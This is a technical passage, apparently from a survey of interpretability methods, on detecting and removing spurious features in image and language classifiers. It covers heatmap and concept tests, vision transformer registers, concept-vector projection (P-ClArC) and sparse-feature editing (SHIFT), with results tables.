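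The middle row of the table, which is harder to interpret, represents a user who sees only ordinary images, such as horse photographs without the copyright tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such a user would get no warning from the heatmaps. By their rule of thumb, though, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so the heatmaps of the two networks differed. But a user normally has only one network. Even with a clean one for comparison, the user would need to know how much the heatmaps of two clean networks differ.

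Two other families of explanation had the same basic limit. One was TCAV, which uses concept vectors to measure how sensitive a network is to a chosen concept. It was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but struggled with the blur. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as parts of the hand, the results did not reveal that a network relied on a planted signal.

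The other family of methods ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. Influence is how much the error on one test image would change if a training image counted for more in training. Given an X-ray with the tag, the method ranked more tagged training images near the top for a network that relied on the tag than for one that did not. But someone had to choose a tagged X-ray and notice what the top images had in common. A standard quality measure, the share of top-ranked training images from the correct class, improved when the network relied on the tag.

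Automatic concept discovery did not remove the need to suspect a specific problem first. Adebayo and colleagues cut images into segments and treated each segment as a possible concept. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Finally, 200 people rated networks on the same 1-to-5 scale. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals.

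| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made unwarned participants a little more cautious about the spurious network. Their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, instead of 4. Only participants who had both a warning and the TCAV scores tended to reject the network.

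### A classifier that reads explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations might contain the information even if people fail to see it. They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could identify which kind of network had produced each explanation from the remaining 60.

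The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means it found nothing useful. The idea comes from information theory, where a perfectly trained classifier's average error in bits is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If both kinds of network produce the same explanations, the divergence is 0 and the classifier can only guess. In practice, the classifiers were imperfect and the error was hard to estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy.

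The first test applied the older measures to artificial heatmaps. An ideal heatmap, with all its relevance on the signal when the network relied on it, scored 1.000 on structural similarity (SSIM) to the known signal. Pure random noise scored 0.965. The new score separated the two clearly, at 0.823 and 0.512. A high SSIM on these simple images was therefore almost meaningless without a baseline.

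Cardozo and colleagues then used real explanations of networks that classify simple shapes. The signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. On a set of coloured 3D shapes, the classifier identified the kind of network from a heatmap with 98.7% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was at least 98.4% even for pictures that had no signal and came from a class the signal had never accompanied. They saw nothing in these heatmaps that would have warned a person. On a simpler set of 2D shapes, accuracy on such pictures was only 59% to 69%.

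This answers part of the objection. Heatmaps of ordinary images can contain traces of a spurious feature even when human readers fail to find them. But the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled as relying on this signal or not, and someone who does not suspect the signal cannot build that collection. A classifier that learned from many kinds of planted signal and then recognised a new kind would be more useful, but this experiment did not test that.

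### Explanations of untrained networks

More generally, an explanation may have nothing to do with what a network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analyses of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

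Méloux and colleagues collect similar results for neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Heatmaps of such networks can look plausible, and classifiers can find concepts in their activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared sparse autoencoders for trained and random language models of many sizes, and found that their features often received similar automatic ratings for interpretability.

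The remedy that Méloux and colleagues propose is a hypothesis test. An engineer applies the explanation method to the trained network and records a score for how well the explanation fits. The engineer then repeats the whole procedure on *B* random versions of the network. If *k* of them score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

If three of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. The p-value can fall below 0.05 only with at least 20 random networks.

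Researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of each layer of BERT, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Many people use the same step to find a concept vector. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer was their accuracy statistically distinguishable from that of classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT. A classifier's high accuracy is therefore poor evidence that training made the network represent the concept. BERT may still contain information about sentiment, because the words themselves hold much of it and it can survive a pass through random layers.

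Beating random networks still does not show that the network uses the concept, since a trained network can represent something that has no effect on its output. Several explanations may also fit equally well. In an example by Méloux and colleagues, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Setting just one neuron to 0 never changes the output, because the other still holds a copy of the input. Someone who only removed one neuron at a time would therefore conclude that neither mattered. But when the input is 0, setting either neuron to 1 changes the output.

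Méloux and colleagues argue that a test of an explanation's usefulness can fail in the same way if it has no baseline, though they have some sympathy for the view that an explanation only has to be useful. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. That seems right for debugging too, because an engineer can get a suspicion from an unreliable heatmap as long as someone tests the suspicion before changing the network.

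In their position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation should meet three standards. It should be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, holding across repeated runs and on other kinds of input. It should also predict behaviour that nobody has measured yet. They judge that none of four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders, currently meets all three standards.

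One example is a network that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that one neuron causes the masculine form, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would mean the network chooses gender by profession, or it could represent "male", which would be a legitimate reason to use the masculine form. The training examples can't distinguish these explanations, but an engineer can test them with sentences about a female doctor or a man with another job, where they predict different activations. If the engineer removed the neuron because they thought it represented "doctor" when it actually represented "male", the network could get worse at translating sentences about men.

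### Adding and removing the suspect feature

The most direct test is to add the suspect feature to inputs that lack it, remove it from inputs that have it, and measure how the predictions change. The spurious score already involves adding the feature, and the researchers who found the horse tag added and removed it by hand on single pictures. A fuller test uses many pictures and includes a control, because any edit can change a network's predictions. The control should be an irrelevant change of the same size, for example one with the same area and the same total change in pixel values.

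Suppose an explanation suggests that a network classifying skin lesions as melanoma or harmless treats band-aids as a sign of a harmless lesion. The numbers in this example are invented. The engineer pastes a band-aid beside the lesion in 200 photographs of melanomas that have no band-aid and that the network classifies correctly. As a control, the engineer pastes a patch of scrambled band-aid pixels in the same place in a second copy of each photograph. To test the effect of removing a band-aid, the engineer paints skin over the band-aid in 100 photographs of harmless lesions. The control for this test is to repaint an equally large area of background, changing the pixels by the same amount.

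| Test (invented numbers) | Photographs | Switched after the suspect change | Switched after the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a band-aid | 200 | 58 (29%) | 12 (6%) | 23 points |
| Remove a band-aid | 100 | 3 (3%) | 2 (2%) | 1 point |

Without the control, the engineer would have estimated the effect of adding a band-aid as 29 points instead of 23. To check that the difference is not due to chance, the engineer can look at individual photographs. Suppose that 50 switched only with the band-aid, 4 only with the patch and 8 with both. If band-aids were no worse than patches, the 54 photographs that switched only once would split about evenly. A split as uneven as 50 to 4 would then happen by chance less than once in a billion times.

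Removing the band-aid seems to have almost no effect because these lesions look harmless even without it, so the network has other evidence for its answer. The same was true of the network with two copies of its input. The probabilities are more sensitive to removal than the final answers. If the average probability of "harmless" fell from 0.95 to 0.86 after removal but only to 0.94 in the control, the band-aid was contributing to the prediction. The engineer should conclude that the network uses band-aids, and that they are most dangerous beside a melanoma.

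The same test can also suggest that a feature needs no correction. Suppose a heatmap also highlights a ruler, and pasting a ruler into the 200 melanoma photographs switches the network's prediction on 13 of them, while the control switches 12. That difference is no reason to change the network, although a test with 200 photographs could still miss an effect of two or three percentage points. Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations on networks with scores above 0.85 or below 0.1. The band-aid's score of 0.29 falls between those ranges, as many real networks probably do, and there the effect a heatmap could reveal is weaker.

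Insertion also works for a blurred background, the case where the heatmaps did worst, because blurring a background is easy. But someone has to think of testing for blur first. The test also needs a feature that people can add or remove cleanly, and nobody knows how to make a chest X-ray look as if it came from Mount Sinai. For a feature like that, it is better to retrain the network on differently balanced data, as the X-ray researchers did.

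## Changing a network's design to raise benchmark accuracy

Some faults come from a network's design rather than its training data. Engineers fix these by changing the architecture, meaning the size, number and arrangement of the layers, usually to raise benchmark accuracy. They then usually have to retrain the network from scratch. This practice began with a 2013 change to the filters of an image classifier.

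### Looking inside the 2012 ImageNet winner

In 2012 a deep network by Krizhevsky and colleagues won the ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against about 26% for the runner-up. Top-5 error is the share of pictures whose right class is missing from the five best guesses. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that nobody knew why such networks worked so well, which left trial and error as the only way to improve them.

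The network is convolutional. Each filter in its first layer is an 11 by 11 grid of weights that slides across the image 4 pixels at a time, a step size called the stride. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a feature map, a grid that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. A rectifier then turns negative values into zero, and in some layers max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

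Researchers can view first-layer filters as small images because their weights apply directly to pixels. Deeper filters apply to other feature maps, so their weights are hard to interpret by eye. Zeiler and Fergus visualized what these filters respond to with a deconvolutional network, which keeps one activation in a layer, sets the others to zero, and maps the result back to pixels.

It repeats three steps for each layer. First, it unpools by putting each value back where the network recorded the maximum during the forward pass and filling the rest of the neighbourhood with zeros. It then rectifies the result. Finally, it filters by multiplying each value by the filter's weights and adding the products to the positions the filter had covered.

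For example, sliding a filter with the weights 2 and −1 along a row of five pixels, 0, 4, 1, 0, 0, with a stride of 1 gives −4, 7, 2, 0. The rectifier turns the −4 into 0, and pooling in pairs leaves 7 and 2. To explain the 7, the deconvolutional network sets the 2 to 0 and unpools to 0, 7, 0, 0. Filtering then gives 0, 14, −7, 0, 0. This bright pixel with a dark one to its right is the pattern the filter responds to, at the place where it responded. The third pixel was not dark in the input, so the picture is not a copy of the input.

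For each filter, Zeiler and Fergus looked at the nine strongest activations. The projections showed that one filter in the fifth layer was responding to the grass in the background of nine photographs that otherwise seemed to have nothing in common. They also slid a grey square over a few test images. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the part shown in the projection.

### Smaller filters and a shorter stride

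The winning network's first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. Some were "dead", with no distinct pattern. The second-layer projections showed aliasing, which happens when a network samples an image too coarsely.

Suppose a picture contains stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. A filter with a stride of 4 is applied every 4 pixels, so it samples the stripes at a slightly different point each time and returns to the same point only after 20 pixels. The feature map then shows broad stripes, 20 pixels apart, that are not in the picture. A stride of 2 samples often enough to record the real stripes.

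Zeiler and Fergus cut the first-layer filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The new network had no aliasing, fewer dead filters, and a lower error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| Network | Did the pictures suggest the change? | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2012 winner | – | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Smaller filters, shorter stride | Yes | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| The same, with three middle layers widened | No | 37.5% | 16.0% |

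The first improvement means that 1,050 more images were classified correctly. Differences between training runs probably don't explain it, because the copy's top-1 error was within 0.2 points of the original's.

It is less clear that the pictures were responsible for the gain. Zeiler and Fergus also tried ten variants in which they resized or removed layers. The best one widened the middle layers, which no picture had suggested, and gained another 0.9 points. Six did worse than the network they started from. The change based on pictures gained more than twice as much as the best of these variants. But they removed layers to learn which ones mattered, so the variants are not a fair sample of changes made without pictures. A fair test would have tried other filter sizes and strides chosen without looking at the pictures, such as 9 by 9 with a stride of 3, and they report no such test.

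The 2.1 points also combine several changes. Besides the filter size and stride, the new network had full connections in three layers where the original had sparse ones because it was split across two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus also scaled down any filter whose weights grew too large, after seeing a few filters dominate the first layer. Halving the stride applies the first layer's filters at four times as many positions, so later layers receive more detail, which might have helped regardless of what the visualizations showed.

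Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, tested similar design choices on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs. They did not use pictures of features to choose the designs, but their results supported the same choices as the pictures had. When they removed max pooling from three networks and lengthened the stride of the layer before it, error rose from 12.5% to 13.5%, from 10.2% to 11.0% and from 9.7% to 10.2%. When they instead replaced the pooling with an extra convolution, error fell below the starting point, so the harm came from skipping positions and not from the lack of pooling. They also found that stacks of 3 by 3 filters were enough for the best results.

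Springenberg and colleagues could test many designs in far less computing time than Zeiler and Fergus would have needed. They compared 12 networks at four learning rates each, and each run took up to 10 hours, for a total of at most 20 days on one graphics card. A single ImageNet run took Zeiler and Fergus 12 days. Trying four filter sizes with three strides would have taken them 144 days on the same card, but they could skip that search by using the pictures.

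Their understanding was mostly of the lowest grade. They knew to change the first layer, and they could explain why a shorter stride removes aliasing. But they did not show that aliasing had been causing the errors, or explain why smaller filters should fill in the missing patterns.

### Artifacts in vision transformers

Many newer image networks are vision transformers. These cut an image into patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a token (a list of numbers). Most add a class token that collects information about the whole image. In an attention layer, every token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. An attention map shows how much weight the class token gives each patch, and people often read it as a heatmap.

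*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigates why a method called LOST worked well with a network called DINO but badly with its successor, DINOv2, even though DINOv2 did very well at other tasks. LOST uses a network's internal features to find objects without labels. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in empty parts of the background, which corresponded to tokens with a very large norm (the token's length as a vector). Most norms were below 100, but about 2.4% of the tokens had norms above 150.

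Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what the high-norm tokens contained. The classifiers predicted a patch's position in the image correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were better for identifying the type of aircraft in a photograph, with 79.1% accuracy compared with 17.1% for ordinary tokens. They appeared mainly on patches that looked like their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image, and so loses the content of those patches.

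To give the network somewhere else to store information, they added four extra tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the end. The registers' starting values are learned and are the same for every image. The registers increased computation by less than 2%. After they trained the network from scratch, only the registers had high norms, and the spots were gone.

The share of PASCAL VOC 2007 images in which LOST correctly located an object rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2, and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III, a network trained on class labels. With OpenCLIP, trained on captions, it fell from 38.8% to 37.1%, although the artifacts had disappeared from that network too. LOST took its input from a part of OpenCLIP's attention layers where the artifacts had never appeared.

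### Moving the artifacts without retraining

Adding registers requires training a new network, which takes a lot of compute. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the components that produce the high norms in existing networks. In OpenCLIP, the norms jumped at the sixth layer, where fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations on the affected patches. The researchers found such neurons automatically by averaging each neuron's activation over the high-norm positions in many images. They selected the ten neurons with the highest averages in OpenCLIP and the top 45 in DINOv2.

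They then added one blank token to the input. As the network ran, they copied each of these neurons' highest activation to the blank token and set the neuron's activation to zero on every other token. The high norms moved to the blank token, and the attention maps became clean. Applying the same procedure to randomly chosen neurons did not move the high norms, even when the high activations were copied in.

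| DINOv2 (large version) | Unchanged | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| ADE20k, labelling every pixel (higher is better) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| NYU, estimating depth (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Objects located by LOST, VOC 2007 | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |

When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero in OpenCLIP without moving the norms elsewhere, ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. The network therefore depends on whatever produces the artifacts, even though they look like noise.

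In another experiment, they removed the high norms and gave each attention layer a constant to attend to instead, computed once from the average over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%. The constant is the same for every image, so it cannot store information about a particular one. At least in this network, classification therefore does not depend on the stored information that Darcet and colleagues had measured. The network may only need somewhere to put attention weight, because its attention weights must add up to 1. Registers also provide this, so adding them could work even if the original explanation was partly wrong.

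Darcet and colleagues knew what to change, and they correctly predicted that the artifacts would move to the registers. But their explanation of why the network needs registers is now in doubt, and they could not say which aspects of training produce the artifacts. Jiang and colleagues came closer to the highest grade, because they could put the high norms wherever they chose and use them for something new. Writing a false label on an object misled the network CLIP in 50.5% of test photographs. High-norm patches lose their own content, so moving the high norms onto the writing should hide it from the network. Doing this lowered the rate to 7.5%, about the same as the 7.6% achieved by painting over the writing.

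Jiang and colleagues' explanation spared them from retraining the network or searching through sets of neurons. Darcet and colleagues still had to train new networks, but their explanation meant they only needed to compare a few different numbers of registers. Extra memory tokens had existed in language models since 2020, so someone could have tried them in a vision transformer without any explanation, but ImageNet accuracy would have given little reason to keep them.

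### How much accuracy registers add

Several groups have since trained matching networks with and without registers. *DINOv3* (2025) tests a network with 7 billion parameters, and *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with the DINOv2 training method. Each cell shows the score without registers, then with them.

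| Source | Training method | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcet and colleagues | DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 |
| Darcet and colleagues | OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 |
| Darcet and colleagues | DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 |
| *DINOv3* | DINOv3 | 86.4 → 86.6 | 53.2 → 53.0 |
| Marouani and colleagues | DINOv2 | 85.3 → 85.3 | 45.7 → 45.6 |

Only the first row shows a gain on both benchmarks, and the later repetition with the same training method did not reproduce it. Registers reliably clean up attention maps and can greatly help a method like LOST, but they barely improve scores on standard benchmarks.

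Even the small gains may have a cause other than the removal of artifacts. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) compared the four published sizes of DINOv2 with and without registers. ImageNet accuracy was higher with registers by 0.50 points for the small version, 0.38 for the base, 0.68 for the large and 0.39 for the giant. But the small and base versions had no high-norm artifacts even without registers, so removing artifacts cannot explain their gains. The networks with and without registers came from separate training runs, which can differ by chance. Meta also trained the smaller versions to imitate the giant one, so some of its improvement could have carried over to them.

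Engineers have adopted registers anyway, since they add little computation. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes four by default. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), adding them raised image accuracy by 0.3% and accuracy on a video benchmark by 0.8%. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a network that keeps its registers and uses them to pass information between several images of a scene.

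### Rival explanations of the same artifacts

Researchers still disagree about what the high-norm tokens do. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on register tokens and high-norm patch tokens, and concluded that the high-norm ones mostly carry texture and background. However, they used the small DINOv2, one of the versions without artifacts, and selected the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms. This method selects tokens even in a network without artifacts, so these may not be the tokens that Darcet and colleagues described.

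*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) argues that high norms are a symptom, and proposes a different repair. Shi, Yu and Yang think that training with one label per image lets the class token summarise the picture through background patches, which are plentiful. They measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lies inside a box drawn around the object. The rate was 42.7% for a standard vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers, and 68.4% for an older convolutional network.

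Their remedy computes each number in the summary from only the patches where that number is most stable under smoothing. This raised the score to 55.1% and removed the high norms without registers. On a network trained with captions, it raised a segmentation score from 10.7 to 75.9 and ImageNet accuracy from 55.8% to 56.2%. But plain max pooling reached 71.9 on segmentation, so most of that gain does not depend on selecting stable patches. Max pooling did lower ImageNet accuracy to 53.1%.

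Marouani and colleagues ran more of the comparisons that Zeiler and Fergus had left out. They measured how similar the class token and the patch tokens are at each step, and found that the normalisation layer just before attention makes them less similar, even though it applies the same weights to both. They therefore gave the class token its own normalisation weights, which raised the average score on three segmentation benchmarks from 64.5 to 65.6 with 0.05% more parameters. In the first third of the network, they also used separate weights for the next step, which prepares tokens for attention, and the score rose to 66.6.

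They also made the same kind of change in places not identified by the measurements. Separating all the layers in the second half of the network left the score at 64.5. Using separate weights in the blocks that follow attention gave 65.2, slightly worse than separate normalisation alone, despite adding 22% more parameters. The improvement therefore did not come from the extra parameters.

Marouani and colleagues used the measurements to decide where to start, but they still trained more than a dozen versions to find the best arrangement. They had evidence about which part to change and a plausible reason why the change helps, but they could not predict how much other networks would benefit. A smaller network gained only 0.2 points on ADE20k, and a large one trained on class labels did not benefit.

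## Removing a feature from a trained network

Training a new network to get rid of a spurious feature is expensive, and the engineer may no longer have the training data. Several methods instead remove the feature from the existing network, with little or no further training. The hard part is removing it without damaging other features the network needs.

### Projecting out a direction

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, proposed Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), which uses a concept vector to erase a feature from one layer. Let *a* be the layer's activations for some input, *v* the concept vector scaled to a length of 1, and *z* the average activations of examples without the feature. While the network runs, P-ClArC replaces *a* with

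*a*′ = *a* − *v*(*v*·*a*) + *v*(*v*·*z*)

The dot product *v*·*a* measures how far the activations lie along *v*. The second term removes the activations' component along *v*, and the third adds back the average for clean examples. Every input then has the same position along *v*, so the later layers cannot use it to tell inputs apart. The activations do not change in directions perpendicular to *v*.

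Suppose a layer has two neurons, the first for a valid feature and the second for a spurious one. The average activation over clean examples is *z* = (1, 1), and an input with both features has activation *a* = (5, 5). If the concept vector *v* is (0, 1), then *v*·*a* is 5 and *v*·*z* is 1, so the corrected activation is (5, 5) − (0, 5) + (0, 1) = (5, 1). The correction returns the spurious feature to its clean average and leaves the valid one unchanged.

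If the vector is slightly off, at (0.6, 0.8), then *v*·*a* is 7 and *v*·*z* is 1.4, so the edit subtracts 5.6 times the vector, which is (3.36, 4.48). This leaves (1.64, 0.52) and removes about two thirds of the valid feature. The table adds a second input with the same valid feature and no spurious one.

| Input | Before | After, with *v* = (0, 1) | After, with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
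| With the spurious feature | (5, 5) | (5, 1) | (1.64, 0.52) |
| Without it | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | (3.56, −0.92) |

The wrong vector changes the clean input, which needed no correction. It also leaves part of the spurious feature in place, because the two inputs still differ after the edit.

P-ClArC therefore assumes that the network represents every other concept at right angles to *v*, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. If it holds, clean examples all have about the same position along *v*, and the edit barely changes them. The assumption cannot hold exactly in a layer with superposition.

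### Finding a better vector

One remedy is to use a more accurate vector. The covariance method subtracts the average activations of images without the feature from the average of images with it. If those averages are (1, 1) and (1, 5), the difference is (0, 4), which scales to the correct vector (0, 1). But if the images with the spurious feature also tend to have more of the valid one, their average might be (4, 5). The difference is then (3, 4), which scales to the bad vector (0.6, 0.8).

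An engineer can avoid this by using pairs of images that differ only in the spurious feature. In *Reactive Model Correction* (2024), Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues made such pairs by adding a green box to synthetic pictures of birds and a bright reflection to photographs of skin lesions. They recorded how each addition changed the activations of a ResNet-18 and compared that change with several concept vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

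| Method | Images used | Green box | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Pairs | 0.824 | 0.617 |
| Covariance | Ordinary training images | 0.563 | 0.469 |
| Classifier weights | Pairs | 0.101 | 0.343 |
| Classifier weights | Ordinary training images | 0.042 | 0.328 |

The classifier's vector for the green box was almost at right angles to the change the box actually caused, so projecting it out would have removed almost none of that change. Even the best vector had a similarity of only 0.824, so projecting it out leaves about 57% of the change's length. Some of that remainder reflects the loss of the bird's beak, which the box hid in some pictures, rather than the box itself.

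Bareeva and colleagues then found that clean images do not all share one position along the vector. Pale skin and white patches scored high on the vector for reflections, and a dermatologist might need either of them. In the bird pictures, clean images of one species scored high on the vector for the box, because the box had been associated with that species in training.

### Correcting only some inputs

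They addressed this by applying the projection only when it seems necessary for a given input. The network first runs as usual. If a certain condition holds, the engineer's code projects out the feature and runs the later layers again. The condition could be that a separate detector finds the spurious feature in the input, or that the network has predicted a class for which the feature is known to be spurious. The second condition also helps when a feature is spurious for one class but relevant to another. For example, stripes on a hurdle should not count towards "horse", but stripes should count towards "zebra".

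For the bird test, Bareeva and colleagues put the green box into a third of one species' training pictures and relabelled those pictures as the other species. The trained ResNet-18 classified 98.8% of clean pictures correctly, but only 12.1% of pictures with the box. After plain P-ClArC, it classified every picture with the box correctly, but only 40.1% of the clean ones. A network that always predicted the first species would get the same scores. Projecting only when the detector found a box gave 97.6% accuracy on clean pictures and 97.0% on pictures with the box.

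The repair did not work on two other networks, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Neither network correctly classified more than 27.3% of the pictures with the box after any version of the edit, and VGG16 had reached that figure without one. The condition protected the clean pictures, but the projection did not remove the effect of the box.

The results on skin photographs were more mixed. The table shows accuracy on clean photographs and on a test set with a reflection added to every photograph. The conditional version here uses both conditions together.

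| Network | Clean: unedited | Clean: P-ClArC | Clean: conditional | Reflection: unedited | Reflection: P-ClArC | Reflection: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% | 50.1% | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% | 57.9% | 51.7% | 63.0% |

Plain P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean photographs by between 16 and 34 points, while the conditional version barely lowered it. But for ResNet-18, the conditional version also barely helped with reflections, partly because the detector missed some of them. Using the predicted class as the only condition worked better, with accuracies of 59.5%, 47.7% and 65.7% on photographs with a reflection, but it lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean ones by nearly seven points.

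### Editing a sparse last layer by hand

An engineer who doesn't suspect a particular feature cannot fit a concept vector, but can still read the weights in the network's last layer. Setting one of these weights to zero stops one feature from affecting one class. However, there are many weights to check, since the ImageNet network that Neuhaus and colleagues searched had 2,048 for each class.

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) describes how to shorten that list. The engineer keeps the rest of the network and fits a new last layer with an elastic net, which adds a penalty to the training error:

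λ (α Σ|*w*| + ½(1 − α) Σ*w*²)

Here *w* stands for the weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty and α sets the balance between its two parts. The part with absolute values makes some weights exactly zero. Suppose a small weight *w* on some feature lowers the error by 0.3*w*. A penalty of 0.5|*w*| is larger than that reduction, so the best weight is zero. A penalty of 0.5*w*² is much smaller than the reduction when *w* is close to zero, so the feature keeps a weight of 0.3.

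Suppose the class "hummingbird" keeps 20 features after this step. A person can look at the images that activate each feature, find one that responds to bird feeders, and set its weight for "hummingbird" to zero. Other classes can still use that feature, whereas P-ClArC would have erased it for all of them.

The paper applies the technique to both image and language models. In its experiments, people try to predict a model's answers, detect spurious correlations and judge misclassifications. The paper concludes that sparse last layers make networks easier to debug. The technique needs only a final linear layer, which most classifiers have. But the features in that layer are ordinary neurons, and a neuron that responds to feeders may also respond to red flowers, so deleting its weight removes the influence of both.

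### SHIFT: deleting features from a dictionary

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, avoid this problem by editing the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. They worked with Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters, and trained an autoencoder for each part of each layer. It writes the activations *x* at that point as

*x* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *v*ᵢ + *b* + ε(*x*)

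Each *v*ᵢ is a fixed direction from the dictionary, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the strength of that feature for input *x*, which is zero for most features. The term *b* is a constant, and ε(*x*) is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce, between 1% and 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues keep this error term in the calculation, so the model gives exactly the same output as before until someone deletes a feature by setting its *f*ᵢ to zero.

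Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT) is a method for repairing a classifier. It first estimates how much each feature affects the classifier's predictions on its training data. A person then examines the features with large effects and decides which are irrelevant to the task. SHIFT sets those features to zero and can then retrain the classifier on the same data.

Setting a single feature to zero and measuring the change in the classifier's error gives that feature's exact effect. Doing this for every feature would take a separate run of the model each time, and each dictionary has 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. A quicker estimate multiplies the feature's activation by the gradient of the error with respect to that activation. The estimate can be wrong if the error does not change at a steady rate as the activation changes. Suppose the activation is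 3, and the error is flat up to an activation of 1 and then rises by 1 per unit. Deleting the feature lowers the error by 2, but the gradient at 3 is 1, so the estimated drop is 3.

Marks and colleagues instead average the gradient over ten points between zero and the actual activation. In this example the points are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. Six of them lie above 1, so the average gradient is 0.6 and the estimate is 1.8, much closer to the true value.

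### Professors and nurses

SHIFT was tested on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The task was to tell professors from nurses. In the training data every professor was male and every nurse female, so gender predicted the label perfectly. This is harder than the Squares data, where 2% of the images broke the pattern, because no training example separates profession from gender. The classifier was linear and took Pythia-70M's activations from the next-to-last layer as input.

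The first step left 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages of ordinary web text and books that activated it most, and at the words whose probabilities changed most when it was removed. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the task. Many of those 55 made words associated with women more likely in biographies of women.

Marks and colleagues measured the results on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The second column of the table shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% means the answers did not depend on gender. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

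| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Twenty keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 93.4% | 73.2% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
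| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
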